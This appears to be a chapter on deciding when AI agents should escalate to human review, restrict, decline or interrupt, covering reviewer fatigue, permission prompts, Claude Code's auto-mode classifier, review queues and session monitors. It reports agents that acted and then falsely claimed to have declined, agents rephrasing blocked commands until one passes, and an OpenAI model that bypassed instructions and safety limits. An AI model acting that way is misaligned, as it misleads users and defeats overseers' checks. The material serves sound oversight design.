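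Four recent models planned far better when they had all the facts at the start than when they had to ask for them. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 5% to 28% of tasks in the first case and 58% to 98% in the second. The average loss of the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rose from 0.03 to 0.60 when it had to ask, on a scale where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 an impossible one.

The models were poor at identifying which facts mattered. The three that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the plan and 32% to 41% of similar facts that wouldn't. This small difference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the useless ones.

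The solver that identifies the useful facts finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss when the agent doesn't know whether a fact is true, and uses that loss as the fact's value. This ignores probability, so an unlikely fact can count as much as a likely one. An agent that reasoned by expected loss might sensibly not ask some of these questions. A fact's value also depends on what the agent already knows. In one task, the early return of vehicle 1 had a value of 0.353 when the agent knew only the records and 0.007 when it knew all the other facts. A limit on passengers' travel time had no value at first and 0.141 once the agent knew the rest.

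Having a person approve the finished plan can partly substitute for asking good questions. After up to two rejections and revisions, three of the four models had an average loss of at most 0.13 on the small and medium tasks, but all four stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 on the 17 larger ones. People also gave less help than a simulated user did. In 79 sessions, 43% of the human participants' replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary language model in the same role. A reviewer who only rejects a wrong plan prevents an error but doesn't bring the case to a correct outcome, so an operator who counts such rejections as successes will overestimate *q*.

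## Combining automated screening with limited human review

The escalation rules so far assumed that the clerk's review has a fixed price, *e*, and a fixed reliability, *q*. In practice, both depend on how many parcels the agent sends to the clerk. Each parcel the clerk examines leaves less attention for the rest, so a rule that works for a single parcel can be wrong when the agent handles a hundred.

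Suppose a hundred valuable parcels arrive in a day. The clerk starts with perfect reliability, but each parcel sent for review lowers their average reliability for the day by 0.02 percentage points. If the clerk reviews *n* parcels, the average loss per review is 2 + 0.02*n*. Looking the address up and declining after a warning leaves a loss of 3.44.

| Parcels the clerk reviews | Clerk's reliability | Total loss for 100 parcels |
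|---|---|---|
| None (lookup only) | – | 344 |
| 36 at random, lookup for the rest | 99.3% | 318 |
| 72 at random, lookup for the rest | 98.6% | 344 |
| All 100 | 98% | 400 |
| The 18 that get a warning from the lookup | 99.6% | 242 |

With 72 random reviews, the clerk no longer reduces the total loss. An operator who compared averages would still send up to 72 parcels, because below that number a reviewed parcel has a lower average loss than one left to the lookup. But each additional review also makes the others slightly worse. Including that effect, it adds 2 + 0.04*n* to the total loss from reviewed parcels. At *n* = 36, this reaches 3.44, the average loss for a parcel left to the lookup, so further random reviews increase the overall loss. Letting the lookup choose which parcels to review works far better than reviewing either number at random, provided that the clerk is as reliable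 on flagged parcels as on the rest.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same effect with 125 actions by coding agents, such as running shell commands. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, after which each further review lowers reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating everything let through 57% of the dangerous actions, while escalating only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%. With a capacity of 50, escalating everything let through 39%, while the best rate, escalating the riskiest 72%, let through 22%. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers, so the simulation shows that reviewing less can be safer but doesn't establish the best escalation rate for a real team.

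### How carefully people read permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless or that they trust the agent. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Measuring attention requires planting a dangerous command and checking whether the reviewer stops it.

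Anthropic measured how often 1,053 paid testers blocked a dangerous command during coding sessions. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The classifier behind "auto mode", which approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

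The company was testing its own product and published the result when it made auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad approval than an engineer responsible for a live database. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each session included one clearly dangerous command, so the test provides little evidence about subtle ones. The comparison also counts only the dangerous commands caught, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If the fastest clickers saw the most prompts, part of the fall after 50 prompts could reflect which testers got that far.

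Records of real use suggest the same conclusion. A model reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, this comparison covers only flagged sessions, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

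Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved all actions in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not have made an informed choice.

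People seem to scrutinize larger and more readable decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of the rejected plans will have been unwanted rather than dangerous, so the difference doesn't directly measure safety.

### What a person adds to an automated screen

Anthropic's totals make it possible to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

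| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Running a command only if both the person and the classifier allow it would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone, and would have required a human decision on every prompt. Letting the person overrule the classifier's blocks would have stopped only 137 commands (13%). Human review can therefore add almost nothing to automated screening, and it can undo most of the benefit if reviewers can overrule blocks.

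Both calculations assume that people pay as little attention to a few selected prompts as to a constant stream. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second saw only the ten that a model had escalated, including all seven that went too far. A third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

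| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on everything | 18 | 59.6% |
| Saw what the model escalated | 10 | 53.9% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model's screen removed almost half of the prompts, but people did not block a larger share of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, so few decisions were made in advance. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

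A session of 18 prompts is too short to reveal much about fatigue. Some approvals were probably sincere, since 88% of the first group allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Each action had the same neutral description in every group, so a prompt that explained why the model had escalated the action might have worked better. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that reviewers will become careful just because they receive fewer cases.

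*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in agents' normal output to detect when reviewers stop catching them. It also suggests moving people between tasks and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from.

### A screen with two stages

An automated screen has to balance misses against false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode's classifier that does this in two stages. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, skip the classifier. Every other action goes to a fast filter, which answers yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons step by step about the same information before deciding. The second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first because only the final instruction differs.

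The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The designers removed the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification couldn't influence the decision.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed (52 real examples) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

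Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad a miss is. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful:

1. Among the 999 harmless actions, the second stage prevents 8.1% from being blocked, or about 81 false alarms.
2. For the one harmful action, it raises the chance of a miss by 10.4 percentage points, or 0.104 misses.
3. The two effects balance when a miss is as bad as 81 / 0.104, or about 780, false alarms.

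Leaving computation aside, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage is therefore worth using when a miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms. That threshold would be about 77 if one action in 100 were harmful and about 7,800 if one in 10,000 were. The estimate is rough because the 10.4-point increase in misses represents only five or six of the 52 examples. If the true increase were 20 points, the threshold at one in 1,000 would be about 400.

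The loss from a false alarm depends on what happens after a block. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. If a retry counts as a loss of 0.1 and a miss as a loss of 100, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the operator should use the fast filter alone. If every block went to a person, at a loss of 2 each, a miss would be only as bad as 50 false alarms, and the second stage would be well worth having.

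The second stage also shortens the list of blocked actions for a person to review. Per 1,000 actions, the fast filter alone blocks about 86, of which roughly one is harmful. Both stages together block about five, with an 83% chance that the harmful action is among them. A reviewer would find a harmful action in about one of every 92 cases with the filter alone, and in about one of every six with both stages. The shorter list contains 11% fewer harmful actions, so the reviewer would have to catch 90% of those on it to do as well as someone who caught 80% on the longer list. That seems achievable with so many fewer cases, but nobody has measured it.

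In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic says that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that an engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but verifies each call by hand when a session touches production systems.

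### Returning to a person after repeated blocks

Auto mode returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is available to approve actions, as in an automated run, the program stops. This reserves human attention for cases where the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent.

Three blocks in a row are strong evidence of such a dispute. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of blocking three particular harmless actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. In practice, false alarms cluster because a retry often resembles the blocked action, but then the classifier is probably wrong about what the user wants, and a person can settle it. The limit of 20 total blocks is easier to reach by accident. At the same false-alarm rate, a session would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions on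 average.

The fallback can't detect a harmful action that the classifier allows, since no block occurs. Retries also give a harmful action more chances to pass. If an agent keeps rephrasing the same harmful command, and each version has an independent 17% chance of getting through, there is a 43% chance that one will pass before the third block. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal. An operator could therefore set the fallback to trigger after fewer blocks for categories of action where a single miss would be very harmful.

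### Many quick screens and a few careful checks

Screening can also help when the aim is to find a few valuable items in a large pool. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, asks how much a decision-maker can learn by quickly screening *K* records and carefully checking only *B* of them. A share *h* of the records is useful, meaning that a careful check would reveal something relevant. The screen gives each record a score, and *J* is the amount of information, in bits, that the score carries about whether the record is useful. If checking a useful record yields *I* bits on average, the total gain is at most

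*I* × *B* × (*h* + √(0.35 × *JK*/*B*)).

The first term is the result of checking records at random. The second is the most that screening can add, and it grows with the square root of *J* × *K* × *B*. Screening four times as many records doubles this term, as does using a screen that carries four times as much information. A large amount of weak screening can therefore partly replace careful checks. You also proves that simply checking the *B* records with the highest scores achieves growth of the same form when the screen is weak and the share of records checked stays fixed.

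The limit can be far above what a real screen achieves. Suppose 1% of 10,000 records are useful, the operator can check 100, and *J* is 0.001 bits. Random checking finds one useful record. The formula gives a limit of about 20, but if the scores follow a bell curve, checking the 100 highest-scoring records finds only two or three.

The value of screening more records depends on whether it finds exceptionally high scores. If scores follow a bell curve, screening 100,000 records instead of 10,000 raises the average of the top 100 scores only from 2.7 to 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If a few records score far above the rest, the same expansion can more than double that average. An operator can test this by screening larger samples of past data and checking how much the top scores rise.

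The theory assumes that records are independent and that nobody is trying to deceive the screen. It also measures the value of information by how much uncertainty it removes, regardless of the consequences. An operator choosing which agent actions to send for human review should still rank them by the loss that review would prevent.

### When reviewers have a queue

Even a reviewer who never tires can only handle one case at a time, so escalation also causes delay. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

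wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + *v*) / 2] × average review time,

where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). If reviews take five minutes on average and *v* is 1, the waits are:

| Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes |

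Increasing the share of time reviewers are busy from 90% to 95% adds 50 minutes to every case, so an operator who tries to keep them fully occupied will get very long delays.

A screen that saves time on average can still lengthen the queue for human review, because the errors it misses make the time per task more variable. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes about an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with an AI draft. Most drafts need only 30 minutes of review, but 15% contain an error that escapes review and returns later as extra work. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. When more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, the time saved outweighs the added variation and the AI shortens the wait.

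Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add this delay to the reviewer's fee in the escalation rule. The shadow price of the reviewers' time is the delay that one more case imposes on the others, and it rises as the queue grows. With a perfect clerk and a fee of 2, the agent should escalate the valuable parcel when the chance of error exceeds 2% if the clerk is idle, or 5% if the delay costs 3. At a delay cost of 6, escalating costs as much as declining. Above that, the agent should decide every parcel itself, shipping those with a chance of error below 8% and declining the rest.

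A busy period can raise the threshold for human review just as errors become more common. When Bartolucci and Vivo increased the share of risky drafts in their model, the extra review and rework lengthened the queue, and the minimum chance of error that justified any review rose from 10.6% to 32.9%. Each reviewer's choice is sensible given the queue, but more errors go unreviewed. Wang and Rachev find that when the automated system becomes less reliable, the threshold should fall instead, as long as the added risk from acting exceeds the added burden of congestion. An operator therefore needs to know whether the queue has grown because there is more work or because the agent is making more mistakes.

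Raising the threshold also reduces what the operator learns. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where only escalated cases receive an expert's label, which arrives after a delay in the queue. If a system stops escalating cases at a certain confidence level, the operator gets no new evidence about whether that confidence is justified. The paper's algorithm uses a cautious estimate of reliability at each level, which is lower when there are few labels. Cases at those levels are therefore more likely to go to an expert, who supplies the missing labels.

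No threshold can solve a shortage of reviewers. If safety rules require human review of 70 cases a day and the reviewers can handle 60, the backlog grows by ten a day. Wang and Rachev prove that a system in this position must either let the queue grow without limit or break the safety rule. Its operator has to add reviewers or accept less work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) suggests capping review hours and adjusting the price of submitting work to keep demand within the cap, as a congestion charge does for traffic.

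The operator must also decide in advance what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires the system to refuse an action if no reviewer can respond while it is still reversible. Allowing the action by default would remove the safeguard when reviewers are busiest.

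## Restricting, declining or interrupting instead of checking further

A lookup tells the agent more about an address, but a wrong delivery still does as much harm as before. The operator can instead accept the uncertainty and limit the harm. Software agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where their mistakes can't reach real files or customers. For a parcel, the equivalent is a courier service that holds it at a depot until the recipient confirms the order. Suppose this service adds a loss of 1.5 and cuts the loss from a stale address from 100 to 15, because the parcel comes back late instead of disappearing. Holding the valuable parcel then has an expected loss of

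1.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.0.

Looking up the address once and following the report gives an expected loss of 3.44, compared with 3.0 for using the holding service immediately, so the agent should skip the lookup and use the holding service. The lookup is as accurate as before, but it is less valuable now that the agent has a better alternative. Its gross value was 5.56 when the agent could only ship or decline. With the holding service available, the lookup reduces the loss from 3.0 to 2.44, and this gross value of 0.56 is less than the 1 that the lookup adds to the loss. Allowing more lookups doesn't help either, since the best plan that begins with one has an expected loss of 3.17.

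### How a restriction changes which cases to check

Let *k* be the cost of the restriction and *L*′ the loss that an error can still cause under it. Restricting leaves an expected loss of *k* + *pL*′. It beats shipping normally when *p* is above *k* / (*L* − *L*′), and it beats declining when *p* is below (*d* − *k*) / *L*′. For the holding service these limits are 1.8% and 43%. Adding the lookup gives the following results, with the expected loss in brackets:

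| Chance of a stale address | Best decision without the holding service | Best decision with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ship (1.00) | Ship (1.00) |
| 5% | Look up (2.62) | Hold (2.25) |
| 10% | Look up (3.44) | Hold (3.00) |
| 30% | Look up (6.72) | Look up, then hold or decline (5.16) |
| 50% | Decline (8.00) | Look up, then hold or decline (6.50) |
| 80% | Decline (8.00) | Decline (8.00) |

The restriction makes the lookup unnecessary at 5% and 10% but worthwhile at 50%, where a clean report still leaves a 10% chance of error. That is too high for normal shipping but low enough for the holding service. An operator who adds a restriction should therefore recalculate which cases to check, because a list drawn up beforehand can include cases that no longer need checking and omit cases that now do.

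When the stakes are high, it matters whether a restriction caps the loss or reduces it by a percentage. If the parcel's value rises to 1,000 and the service still caps the loss at 15, as a spending limit would, holding the parcel still leaves an expected loss of 3.0. If the service instead removes 85% of the loss, an error still means a loss of 150, and holding the parcel without a lookup leaves 16.5, more than the 8 lost by declining. An agent with one lookup should then use it, hold the parcel after a clean report and decline after a warning, which leaves 5.17. Holding also protects less if the cap sometimes fails. If the depot releases one misaddressed parcel in 20 by mistake, with the full loss of 100, the average loss from a stale address rises from 15 to 19.25, and holding leaves about 3.43, almost the same as the lookup.

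### Reversible steps and the value of waiting

A reversible step limits harm and gives the agent time to learn more before it commits. Two economics papers on land development, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), showed that the prospect of better information is an extra reason to postpone an irreversible step.

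Fisher and Hanemann (1989) describe a two-period version in *Option Value*. A planner can develop a piece of wild land now or later, and development is permanent. The planner knows the first-period benefits but not the second-period ones. If the planner will learn the second-period benefits before choosing again, developing now removes the chance to use that knowledge.

The parcel with *L* = 50 has the same structure. Suppose the customer will confirm or correct the address tomorrow, a day's delay adds a loss of 1, and the agent will cancel the order if the address turns out to be stale. The expected losses are:

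| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ship today | 5 |
| Cancel the order today | 8 |
| Wait a day, learn nothing, then ship | 6 |
| Wait a day, hear from the customer, then ship or cancel | 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8 |

The agent should wait, although comparing only the first two rows would lead it to ship today. The customer's answer lowers the expected loss of waiting from 6 to 1.8. This difference of 4.2 is the *option value* in Fisher and Hanemann's sense, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay adds less than that to the expected loss. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* uses a net figure, which compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments and is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 here. Finance has a related definition, and Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) works out how the two traditions fit together.

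Fisher and Hanemann point out that option value is what information is worth if the decision-maker waits. If a day's delay caused a loss of 5, the option value would still be 4.2, but the agent should ship today, and tomorrow's answer would then be worth nothing to it. The OECD adds that delay has no benefit if nothing can be learned in the meantime, and that the harm may grow during the delay, as it does with global warming.

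In Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical example, the land contains a wild relative of maize that might one day improve the crop. They put the expected future benefit of development at $3.111 billion and that of preservation at only $0.763 billion, but the option value was still $0.328 billion. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop if the immediate benefits were greater by any amount. The OECD found few attempts to measure option value. In one, on forests in Costa Rica, option value mattered less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. An operator with only a rough idea of *L* and *d* may likewise gain more from improving those estimates than from calculating option value.

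The model assumes that information, such as research on the wild plants, arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Software agents often learn by acting, so a small first step can be better than waiting. Suppose an agent has written a program to update 1,000 customer records, and the program has a 10% chance of damaging every record it touches, with a loss of 0.1 for each. Running it on all the records has an expected loss of 10. Suppose the agent instead updates 20 records first and inspects them, which takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. If the program is faulty, the agent also loses 2 for the damaged records and 8 for abandoning the job. The expected loss falls to 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The trial works because the fault is visible immediately. If the program damaged only one record in a hundred, a batch of 20 would contain a damaged record just 18% of the time.

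### When declining does harm

Declining is a safe default only if leaving things as they are is acceptable. If the valuable parcel contains medicine and failing to ship it means a loss of 60, the agent should send it even after a warning, because a 50% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of only 50. The lookup then has no value unless it can also correct the address.

An agent can also decline too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some cancelled first and then found that no suitable seat existed. Stopping at that point left the traveller without a flight, when refusing at the start would have preserved the original booking. An agent should therefore complete read-only steps, such as looking for a seat, before changing anything.

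Liu and colleagues tested whether agents decline when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent had everything it needed. The other task contained a single change that made it wrong to complete, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two records that contradicted each other. The agent had to refuse that task or ask for clarification, without carrying out the critical action. It passed a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both scored 0%, and acting at random could not score above 25%.

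The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but declined correctly in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have declined. The runs in which the agent should have declined ended as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined and took no critical action | 59.9% |
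| Took no critical action, but didn't say that it was declining | 17.8% |
| Delivered the wrong result without declining | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last group is small but dangerous, because the user may believe that nothing has happened. It made up 10.1% of GPT-5.1's runs and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's on tasks that change something.

The agents refused about as often when an action would change files, accounts or bookings (63.0% of runs) as when the task only asked for a report (62.0%). In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light during the task, the agent had already received the evidence from a tool and went ahead anyway, so finding the problem was not the main difficulty. An operator who wants a stricter standard for irreversible actions therefore has to impose it from outside the model, at least for models like these, which date from May 2026 or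 earlier.

Models with similar overall scores can also make very different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% of the pairs, practically the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini acted correctly 90.5% of the time and declined correctly 65.4% of the time, while the figures for Opus were 76.5% and 79.0%. If every failure to decline loses 100 and every failure to act loses 8, then an operator who should decline 5% of real requests has an expected loss per request of 2.45 with Gemini and 2.84 with Opus. At 10%, the losses are 4.14 and 3.79, and Opus has the lower loss above about 7.6%. These figures overstate the losses, since many of the failures to decline did no damage, but an operator still needs both error rates to compare the models.

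### When to interrupt a process

Once a process is running, doing nothing means letting it continue. Suppose an agent is updating records and something suggests that it has gone wrong. The operator can pause it until somebody has looked, or let it run in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that the run is faulty and *H* the harm that a faulty run would do before somebody could look. Let *F* be the loss from holding up a sound run, including idle time and lost work, and *R* the loss from resuming it. The rule follows in three steps:

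1. Letting the process run has an expected loss of *pH*.
2. Pausing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)(*F* + *R*), because only a sound run loses anything by stopping.
3. The operator should pause when the first is larger, which means when *p* exceeds (*F* + *R*) / (*H* + *F* + *R*).

Damage already done doesn't enter the rule, because neither choice can undo it.

Suppose a faulty run does harm of 2 a minute, holding up a sound one loses 0.1 a minute, and resuming it loses 1:

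| Time until somebody can look | *H* | *F* + *R* | Pause if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 2 hours | 240 | 13 | 5.1% |

The longer the process would run unsupervised, the less suspicion is needed to justify a pause. The difficulty of resuming matters most when help is close, because a pause can then prevent little harm. If the system can't save its progress and a false stop also destroys work worth 20, *F* + *R* for a 30-minute unsupervised run rises from 4 to 24, and the threshold for pausing rises from 6.3% to about 29%. Being able to pause and resume therefore lets the operator act on weaker evidence.

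The operator may also be able to wait a few steps for better evidence. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) treats this as a stopping problem that trades accuracy against delay. It proves that giving accuracy more weight never makes an ideal alarm sound earlier, though the proof doesn't cover alarms learned from data.

A system can interrupt a run without discarding the work. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that reacts when a run reaches 100 steps or repeats an expensive action. The system can then return the best result so far or pass the remaining work to a cheaper model. The method limits how often it interrupts sound runs, but whether an interruption helps depends on what the system does next.

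### Stopping and starting again

If the system responds to an alarm by restarting the task, the benefit depends on how often the new attempt succeeds. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35. Both figures fit a case in which half of all runs would fail, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. The system then restarts half of all runs, including 5% of all runs that would have succeeded. If no restarts succeed, the success rate falls by 5 points. If 80% succeed, they add 40 points, for a net gain of 35. The system breaks even when 10% of restarts succeed.

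Jain and Vedam also examined 130 attempts by a coding agent to fix bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. Restarting unfinished attempts after 16 calls appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt. Restarting lowered a second model's success rate by 42.29 points. None of their 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing met the standard of evidence they had set, so the past runs did not firmly support either policy.

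False alarms set a second limit. Restarting is better than never intervening if the share of sound runs that the monitor stops is below

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × share of failures caught × saving per caught failure / loss per false alarm.

Suppose 10% of runs fail and the monitor catches all of them. Stopping a failing run early saves 1 unit, and stopping a sound run by mistake loses 3. The monitor then gives a net benefit only if it stops fewer than 3.7% of sound runs. If each failure would also have caused 20 units of damage, that limit rises to 78%.

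*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied a detailed version of this formula to simulated robots. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would help only if it raised false alarms on fewer than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. A real monitor tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5% was worse than no monitor. The monitors passed standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 judgements, but they passed none of the 15 comparisons with never intervening. The limit is this strict because every failure in the experiment ended with the robot running out of time, so a restart could save only wasted effort. The figures therefore don't apply to an agent that might delete data or send money.

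The same experiment shows how much recovery depends on the available response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the robots to saved moments in failed runs and tried different continuations. In one set of 66 failures, 14 contained a moment from which simply carrying on had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery movement raised the number to 34. In other conditions the script made recovery less likely, so an operator has to test a response before connecting it to an alarm.

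### Small risks over a long sequence

An agent may take hundreds of actions that each look safe. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a serious error, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − 0.999^*n*:

| Steps | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

With *L* = 100, one step has an expected loss of 0.1, too little to justify a check that adds a loss of 1. Over 100 steps, the expected loss from a first error is 9.5, more than the 8 lost by declining the whole task. Checking every step would add a loss of 100. If a sandbox keeps the work from taking effect until the end, one check of the finished result is enough. If that check is right 90% of the time, the expected loss is about 3.4.

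The 9.5% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If one hidden flaw would make every step fail together, the overall chance stays at 0.1%. If the errors never occur together, it is 10%, the sum of the separate chances. The overall chance can't exceed that sum, so an operator who doesn't know how the steps are related can use it as an upper bound.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues built a monitor that calculates such a bound before each risky action (*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, 2026). In their example, an agent uses a tool to remove private data from one file, then merges the result with a second file and prepares to send the merged file to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of containing private data, the second has a 20% chance, and the tool fails 10% of the time.

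1. If these events are independent, the chance that private data survives in the first file is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Combining that with the second file gives 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%.
2. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is private, which raises the first figure to 10%. If the second file is private only on other occasions, the total is 10% + 20% = 30%.

A rule that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more would allow this one under the first calculation and block it under the second. The two calculations can differ much more when a safeguard is repeated, because two runs of the same tool, such as two lookups in the same database, can miss the same data.

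Judging each fact separately can also hide the combined risk. In another example from the paper, two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of containing confidential information. A filter that ignores anything under 50% would pass both. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% if they are independent, and up to 70% if they aren't.

The exact worst-case risk takes too long to calculate for complicated runs, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never underestimates it. On a set of shell-command runs with a risk limit of 20%, the approximation blocked every run whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit and no others. A method that assumed independence caught 60% of those runs, and the best version of separate thresholds caught 71.6%. The approximation took about a fifth of a second on average.

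The researchers tested the calculation on randomly generated input probabilities and counted a run as a violation if its worst-case risk was above the limit, so the results don't show how many real leaks the monitor would prevent. They left out the most complicated runs. Assuming independence was also sometimes too strict. When the files were strongly linked, it overestimated the worst case, and 39% of its blocks at the 20% limit were unnecessary.

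A worst-case bound becomes less useful as a run gets longer. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% risk of error, the bound adds up to 100%, although the risk is 63% if the steps are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can also approach 100% on long runs, and the monitor would then block everything. Asking a person to decide each time would only add to the reviewer's fatigue. Measuring how errors are related gives a tighter bound, and so does running part of the task where its errors can't spread. The limit should be based on the losses, like the 8% threshold for shipping the valuable parcel, which is well below the 20% or 30% in these examples.

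### Monitoring the whole run

Some risks are visible only when a monitor reviews an AI system's actions together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use, it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted, and OpenAI paused access. The company concluded that approving actions one at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result that nobody would have approved.

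OpenAI then added a monitor that checks everything the model has done so far in the session for signs that it is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

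OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The replays could not reproduce each situation exactly, and the model didn't always attempt the same action again. OpenAI restored limited access and said on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

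OpenAI published no rates for missed actions or needless pauses, so outsiders can't calculate whether the monitor intervenes at the right point. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. A conservative setting is easier to justify for a pause than for a shutdown, because a user who finds nothing wrong can resume the session and lose only the time it was paused.

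## Where expected-loss estimates mislead

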